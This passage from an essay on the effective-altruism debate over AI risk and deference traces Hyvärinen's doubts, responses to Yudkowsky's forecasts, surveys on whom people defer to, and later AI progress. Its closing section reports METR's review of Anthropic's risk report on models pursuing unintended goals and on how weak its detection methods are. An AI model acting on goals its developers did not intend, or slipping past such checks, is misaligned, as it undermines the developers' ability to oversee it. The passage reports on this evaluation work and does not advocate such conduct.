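or about 40%, nearly three times his. She was the more pessimistic of the two about what would happen once AGI existed. That figure is rough, because her 99% was for a modest kind of superintelligence, such as a team of AGIs that outdoes a team of people by communicating better. She gave a much lower probability to the kind Bostrom describes. The total also leaves out powerful AI systems that aren't general, which she thought might be dangerous too.

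Barten replied that nobody knew whether researchers would find the missing algorithms. He thought it overconfident to be 99% sure that thousands of people would fail to find them in a hundred years. Hyvärinen said that her doubts were more about data. Someone building an automatic doctor could have patients photograph themselves and take their own temperature, but patients can't easily record whether a joint moves normally. Human doctors feel this by hand, and nobody will have a record of what they feel unless they start wearing gloves that track it.

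Barten pointed out that human doctors don't need a huge data set of joints. They have general intelligence first and then learn a particular skill from a few examples, and an AGI could presumably do the same, or collect the data it lacked. Hyvärinen granted this but still had a gut feeling that nobody could develop such intelligence from text alone. In a later reply she was less sure of that, since a model trained on text might learn what words refer to by talking with people. She told him that her opinions kept changing, which seemed like a good thing in her case.

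None of this justified a figure as low as 1%. A shortage of data is a reason to expect AGI later, but ruling it out almost completely for a century requires confidence that nobody will get around the shortage, and she had just accepted that someone might. The exercise was still useful because she and Barten worked out where they disagreed in a few messages, which she had not managed in years of exchanging links with her friends.

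### Other people's reasons

Eighteen days after Hyvärinen's post, Julia Wise described in *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (2022) how she had come to worry about AI after years of resisting the idea. She first read about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011. She could see how a badly designed AI might end everything, but she was devoted to global health and didn't want another cause competing for the money. The people concerned about AI also all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture.

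In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's, a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, grew alarmed at how soon powerful AI might arrive. Wise felt that this friend was one of her own people, and the friend's concern made her take the danger seriously. She looked again at what anyone could do about it only after that. She also noticed that she worried more when depressed that the lives of people and animals contained more suffering than happiness, and that having children had given her a gut feeling that it was extremely important for them to live long and healthy lives.

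Wise concluded that a subculture's style tells you little about whether it is right. In January 2024 a commenter, Spencer Becker-Kahn, pointed out that her story seemed to show the opposite. A friend she identified with had made her feel that she should care, and she had neither worked through the arguments nor found a set of experts to defer to. Wise agreed with all of this. She wrote that people do decide which arguments to look into for arbitrary and tribal reasons, and that she would have preferred a better method.

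Hyvärinen had friends like this too, and they were worried about AI, but their concern didn't affect her in the same way. She also had colleagues and professors who weren't worried. Wise wasn't choosing between two groups of people she trusted, and one friend was enough to change which arguments she paid attention to.

The conflict between friends in EA and researchers at university was sharper for a lapsed member of a Finnish EA group. On 1 September 2022, this writer published an account of negative feelings about the AI risk discussion and praised Hyvärinen's post for describing similar ones. The writer had worked on language models at university and at a language technology company. Friends had rearranged their lives around EA, while the writer had stopped going to meetings, largely because of AI. A university lecturer had described fear of AI as absurd, and most researchers the writer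 had met there were hostile to the idea. The writer asked why they should trust friends in EA when respected researchers advised staying as far away from them as possible.

The writer also argued that nobody can disprove a danger set in an unspecified future, that the field published too little peer-reviewed research, and that no one could show that present safety work would affect machines built on unknown principles. Only the third argument directly concerns where to give money, and it is the strongest, since a danger can be real without anybody knowing how to reduce it. The first argument proves less than the writer wanted, because the prediction that AGI will never arrive is just as hard to test in advance.

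A commenter who had also once been sceptical replied with a list of mainstream researchers and institutions that took the risk seriously. The commenter wrote that their concerns might be misguided, but probably not for a reason obvious to anyone with basic knowledge of AI, because the worried experts would have noticed it. This argument from deference works well against quick dismissals like the lecturer's, but it works equally well against claims that the danger is obvious, since the unworried experts would presumably have noticed an obvious proof.

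Some years later another reader asked whether recent developments had changed the writer's mind, and they mostly hadn't. The writer thought progress had been largely incremental, dependent on exponentially more computing power, and confined to skills such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. The writer also thought that AI creative writing had not improved and might even have got worse.

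If AI got much better at work that no program can check, that would be evidence against this assessment and would also suggest that Hyvärinen's 1% is too low. It would not resolve the writer's separate doubt about whether safety work achieves anything.

### What machine learning researchers like to read

Hyvärinen had found her three admirers of *Superintelligence* on an AI safety course, so they were hardly typical of people in machine learning. Vael Gates (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reported a pilot study with Collin Burns that mostly avoids this problem. Gates and Burns randomly selected researchers who had papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 28 of them read or watched short introductions to AI safety. These researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and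 how informative it was.

Jacob Steinhardt's series of blog posts *More is Different for AI* came first on all three questions. A talk by Gates about AI researchers' opinions and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next overall. The researchers liked two introductions by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith least, although Gates and Burns thought both were great and knew that EA members liked them. In their written answers, researchers often asked for empirical evidence and the views of people who build AI. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

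Hyvärinen had made several of the same complaints, so her reactions were probably not as unusual as she feared. The study tested only short material, so it can't show whether *Superintelligence* would have persuaded these people. It suggests that a long philosophical book is a poor first choice for most of them, whatever effect *Superintelligence* had on her three correspondents.

Readers of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* noticed a more serious limitation. The study had measured whether researchers approved of the texts, but not whether anyone had changed their mind. Steinhardt's posts barely mention the problem of making AI safe and make no explicit claim about human extinction. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before. Another suspected that the researchers were reacting to status, and suggested showing them the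 same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be time or money to test it.

Gates had better evidence about changed minds from a different project, which involved interviewing 97 AI researchers and discussing the risks from advanced AI with each of them. When asked five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People may overstate such effects to an interviewer they liked, and an effect on their beliefs need not mean they became more concerned. But the result somewhat supports Hyvärinen's plan to stop collecting links and find a patient person to talk to.

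### Reception

In November 2022, Hyvärinen's post won first place among 53 entries in a contest for writing about community building, the work of recruiting and supporting EA members. The prize fits the way most readers had used the post, as information about how arguments for AI safety come across to a technically trained outsider.

By August 2026 the Forum's copy of *How I failed to form views on AI safety* listed five pages that linked to it: the contest announcement, the Finnish writer's account, a post encouraging people to write on the Forum, another about models of community building, and a February 2023 LessWrong comment on a post about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. None of the main essays on deference was among them.

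Hyvärinen seems never to have announced a conclusion. In a later comment collected in *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*, she wrote that she had looked in various places and still had no idea what the best current AI forecasts were, or what the best estimate was of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Most of her other later comments are about running local groups. In March 2026 her profile still described her as "confused about AI safety".

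## The dispute over deference from June 2022 to 2026

While readers were still responding to Hyvärinen's post, other members of the movement wrote about deference directly. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring* (2022) distinguished two kinds. People defer epistemically when they adopt someone's view because they think that person knows better, which lets them use knowledge they don't have themselves. They defer to authority when a formal or social expectation requires them to go along, which lets a group act together. The dispute of the following months was mainly about epistemic deference, though a newcomer who takes up the career everyone around them recommends may be doing both.

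### Who should defer, and on what

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) wrote that he often talked to highly involved members who had settled on a cause or a career without investigating it themselves. Savoie had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. He traced the habit to donors who rely on GiveWell, whose full-time staff compare charities, and he thought those donors were usually right to rely on it. But he considered "defer more" and "defer less" equally poor advice for a whole community, since a driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, while a hobbyist with thousands of hours of practice may know more than the mechanic about a rare part.

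Savoie illustrated the point with two invented donors. John has read one book about EA, works in another field, and gives 10% of his income to charities GiveWell recommends. Savoie thought this was ideal for someone with so little time. Sally has led a student group, works for an EA organisation and knows of projects that most members haven't heard of. She spends several dozen hours looking into a few of them, then divides her donation equally among the movement's grantmaking funds because the grantmakers know more. Savoie called this a real loss. Sally could have been a grantmaker herself if she had happened to get a different job, and the choice between the funds depends partly on her values, which the grantmakers can't know for her.

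Savoie suggested, as a rough guide, that someone with a year or two in a local group should look into which cause is best. He meant reading the original arguments and the best critics, because asking the group's leader would "just be a different deferral". On this view, Hyvärinen was right to keep reading even though Nanda and Irving would have excused her from it, and the people who relied on her opinion had not investigated the question themselves.

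Daniel Kokotajlo asked what Savoie was comparing EA with. Graduate students and law students seemed to him to defer just as much, but they said "I think X", whereas EA members admitted where they got the view. Another commenter answered that EA deferred a lot by its own professed standards. Kokotajlo accepted this and added that he had been particularly frustrated by too much deference on AI timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive).

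Stefan Schubert thought many EA members deferred too little. He believed that people naturally give their own beliefs far too much weight, and that EA members had moved away from this, but he doubted they had moved far enough. He often read criticisms of long-standing EA practices by people who, he thought, should have asked whether others had already considered the matter for longer. When a commenter asked for specific cases, he offered only general patterns. He admitted that anyone convinced by the criticisms would disagree with him about who had deferred too little.

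Savoie replied that experienced people had advised against starting several organisations that went on to do a lot of good, including his own. He also named the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but it collapsed five months later and its founder was convicted of fraud, so that example now supports the advisers. His better argument was that a research institute tends to hire people who already share its outlook, so the thousands of hours its experts spend thinking may be little evidence that the outlook is correct. Members also tended to assume that somebody had compared all the causes carefully, when often nobody had.

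The commenter Emrik thought the right amount of deference also depends on a person's role. Someone allocating money needs accurate beliefs now and should borrow them freely from others, but other people should be wary of copying those secondhand beliefs. An explorer is looking for what others have missed and should try not to end up believing the same things they do. A forecaster needs beliefs that are safe for others to copy. Hyvärinen had unintentionally become a kind of forecaster for her local group, so it mattered that her doubts were vague.

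### Yudkowsky's past predictions

Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, asked how far people should trust Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done more than almost anyone to develop the case for AI risk and had helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, so people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel, who researched AI governance, put the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He feared that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate because of who he was, and argued that it deserved no more weight than the estimate of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

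Garfinkel supported this with a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing an AI that could improve its own code, and whose abilities would then grow explosively. Hanson thought progress would depend more on computing power and on what a system had learned. Garfinkel judged that the following decade had fit Hanson's view better.

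Garfinkel's other examples were about overconfidence. He thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite large gaps in them, had relied too much on theorems about rational choice, and had never publicly addressed his earlier mistakes. Garfinkel called the whole list "cherry-picked" and expected that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better.

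One commenter compared the 1999 prediction to a bad high-school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age start an organisation and spend years on the belief that a new technology is about to kill everyone, and that the belief closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one. Separating the examples would be fairer to both sides. The first two are real mistakes, though old ones. The arguments about AI count as mistakes only for readers who already think they fail, so they don't help someone who can't judge the arguments and wants a track record instead.

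Richard Ngo objected to judging thinkers by this kind of record at all. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that other researchers have cleaner records mostly because they never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, not which probabilities to copy. He also warned that scoring people this way rewards those who report only views they have already adjusted toward other people's, so that people end up deferring to others who are themselves deferring. Garfinkel answered that someone with good ideas may still give poor probabilities. He said that by 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

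Rohin Shah gave an example of why the number matters. Work to prevent a deadly pandemic protects humanity's future only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If the chance of destruction by AI is 50%, that halves the value of the work. If it is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's, the work matters in one case out of 10,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of

0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000.

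Ngo thought nobody should copy Yudkowsky's literal figures. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. A person who halves his confidence to 45%, and then gives him 30% of the weight, arrives at

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205,

or about twice the 10% they would have had without him. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in so uncertain a field. Shah replied that by this method hardly any project could ever look more than ten times better than another, which defeats the purpose of comparing them.

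Ngo eventually proposed dividing one's resources among several coherent worldviews and using each share for whatever is most important according to that worldview. Shah found this reasonable, but noted that cutting one worldview's share from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources, so it still matters how much one trusts Yudkowsky. The proposal also suits a funder better than a person choosing a single career. Ngo thought deference should play a much smaller part in deciding what to work on than in deciding where money goes.

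### What a borrowed opinion leaves out

Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had never asked anyone to defer to him and had often complained about people doing so. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticized deference in *Dangers of deference*, written in September 2022. His main argument is that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they can't use it to plan or revise it correctly when something changes. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 only because an expert does has to wait for the expert to say whether a surprising new system should change the date.

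Benson-Tilsen thought this also makes people less curious. If a person is going to defer anyway, new information won't change what they believe, so they stop looking for it. Choosing experts by how many people already defer to them makes the problem worse.

Deferrers also risk copying a belief that the expert doesn't hold, because they often guess at a person's beliefs from behaviour, and the person may only be pretending to keep up appearances. Hyvärinen could have misled a newcomer this way in her "AI safety compatible" mode, because she sounded as if she had accepted the case for AI risk.

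One reader preferred the term "delegating" beliefs, because delegation is a deliberate choice. The reader thought delegating saved a great deal of effort and probably made people more accurate, provided they delegated to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Benson-Tilsen had not denied that deferring is often sensible. But mainstream opinion was a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people from six leading AI research venues and found that the expected wait for human-level AI had fallen by one to five decades since a similar survey fourteen months earlier. Anyone who had delegated the question to machine learning researchers in 2022 would have needed to notice the change.

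Another reader suggested deferring only about what is worth investigating. If someone trustworthy holds a surprising view, one can look into the same things they did without adopting the view first. Benson-Tilsen liked this and added that one can also trust a person's account of their theory without trusting that the theory is true. Hyvärinen had been trying to do this, but it only works if people can explain their theories, and many of the people she asked couldn't.

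Benson-Tilsen also advised people to give substantial weight to what they can see for themselves. But Hyvärinen had seen for herself how often machine learning projects failed for lack of data, and this led her to expect too little of the technology.

### Saying whom one defers to

Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, proposed a smaller change, asking people who state a timeline to say where they got it and people who hear one to ask. Someone stating a timeline might say that they put their own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought, that they simply trust a named researcher, or that they have no independent view and don't know whom to trust. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted a date for AGI had worked it out themselves, and that everyone treated these dates as independent when they all came from perhaps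 ten people.

Emrik's comments under Savoie's post help explain why the source matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people start at even odds. One finds evidence that favours a claim 4 to 1 and reaches 80%. The other finds separate evidence that favours it 2 to 1 and reaches 67%. Averaging would bring the first person down to about 73%, but the combined evidence gives

4 × 2 = 8, or odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

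If the second person had found nothing and had only discounted the first person's opinion a little, the first should stay at 80%. So the same reply of "67%" can be a reason to become more confident or no reason to change at all.

A commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, recalled more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain capability. Hardly any could say why, only that they had heard it from clever friends. The friends he asked traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, but the dozen people still counted as only one source.

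Emrik doubted that people always know when they are deferring. Someone who hears a technical argument from an expert may think the argument persuaded them, when they were looking for an excuse to trust the expert. Clarke admitted to doing this often. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described the reverse mistake, in which people hear a well-known sceptic say that deep learning can't produce AGI and become more convinced that it will. Asking for names would reveal some of this, but only as far as people understand their own reasons.

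In October 2022, Clarke surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum or LessWrong about whom they deferred to, and published the results as *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Respondents named the three sources they deferred to most, and could name themselves. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly. Clarke thought some of these people's views were highly correlated, so grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together.

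The respondents had volunteered, so they may not represent even the two forums. The survey didn't ask how much weight they gave each source, or define the line between deferring and having one's own impression. Clarke was surprised by how many named themselves and thought some might have done so because having an inside view is "cool". A commenter suggested that the survey showed only whom people claim to defer to. The results fit Clarke's worry that a few people supplied most of the dates, but they can't show how large the resulting error was.

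In Hyvärinen's local group, Clarke's rule would have helped her listeners more than it helped her. The person who took AI risk less seriously because of her would have had to say so and ask how she had reached her opinion. She could have answered, much as in one of Clarke's sample replies, that she had no independent view and didn't know whom to trust. Nobody could then have mistaken her doubts for a professional judgement. Her friends would also have told her sooner that they had believed AI was important before they read anything. But she already knew that experts disagreed, and she could not have learned which of them was right from a list of whom everyone trusted.

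### Deferring after the forecasts changed

Some people later took deference further than any of these writers had recommended. One writer on the EA Forum recalled asking why anyone should have opinions on AI timelines when people like Kokotajlo and Cotra were cleverer, better informed and had put in thousands more hours. The writer half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's date. The writer eventually stopped deferring this way, partly because a person who defers blindly can't update, and partly because choosing the forecasters already takes judgement. Thinking about whom to trust had felt rigorous and humble to the writer, but it had also been a way to avoid learning about AI. A campaigner for a pause in AI development argued against worrying about dates because a good plan should work whether AGI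 comes early or late.

In 2026 a former Vox journalist argued for trusting the people who had worried about AI from the beginning. After attending an EA conference in 2015, he had written that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. He now called this a mistake. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, but had since learned that such institutions are not very good at predicting the future. He now gave much more weight to the views of the small community that had expected rapid progress, and cited the accuracy of Cotra's predictions for 2025. He still found some of the community's forecasts unlikely, such as economic growth of 30% a year, but would no longer dismiss them.

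By then he worked for the former Open Philanthropy, so he was praising people close to his employer. A reader also objected that being right about the speed of AI progress doesn't show that the community has made AI any safer. The case for deference also depends on the starting date. Someone who deferred to Yudkowsky's dates in 2001 would have been badly wrong. Someone who followed Cotra or Kokotajlo in 2022 would have been much closer than Hyvärinen, who gave AGI a 1% chance within a century.

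Progress since then counts heavily against her figure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest public model. Freelance projects are much more varied than mathematics or coding exercises, so this increase is also evidence against the Finnish writer's view that progress was confined to skills that a program can check.

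In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that Kokotajlo founded, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Those odds are about 50 to 180 times the odds Hyvärinen gave AGI for the whole century. This forecast can't show that people who expected fast progress were right, because those same people made it. Better evidence comes from what AI systems can already do and from a test Lewis had suggested, which is to see which of two disagreeing groups changes its mind. On timing, the machine learning researchers moved towards the people who had expected AGI soon.

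Deferring even to a good forecaster requires following their views closely. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspaper reports that it had pushed back its forecast dates contained substantial errors. A reader who relied on those reports would have had a distorted picture of the group's view, and by November an outdated one.

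Faster AI progress makes the danger more urgent if it is real, but doesn't settle whether Garfinkel's few per cent chance of catastrophe or Yudkowsky's near certainty was closer. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting on goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

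METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, so outsiders have to take part of its judgement on trust. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed the risk was low, and not why, will have no reason to reconsider when more capable models arrive, even though METR's conclusion may no longer hold.
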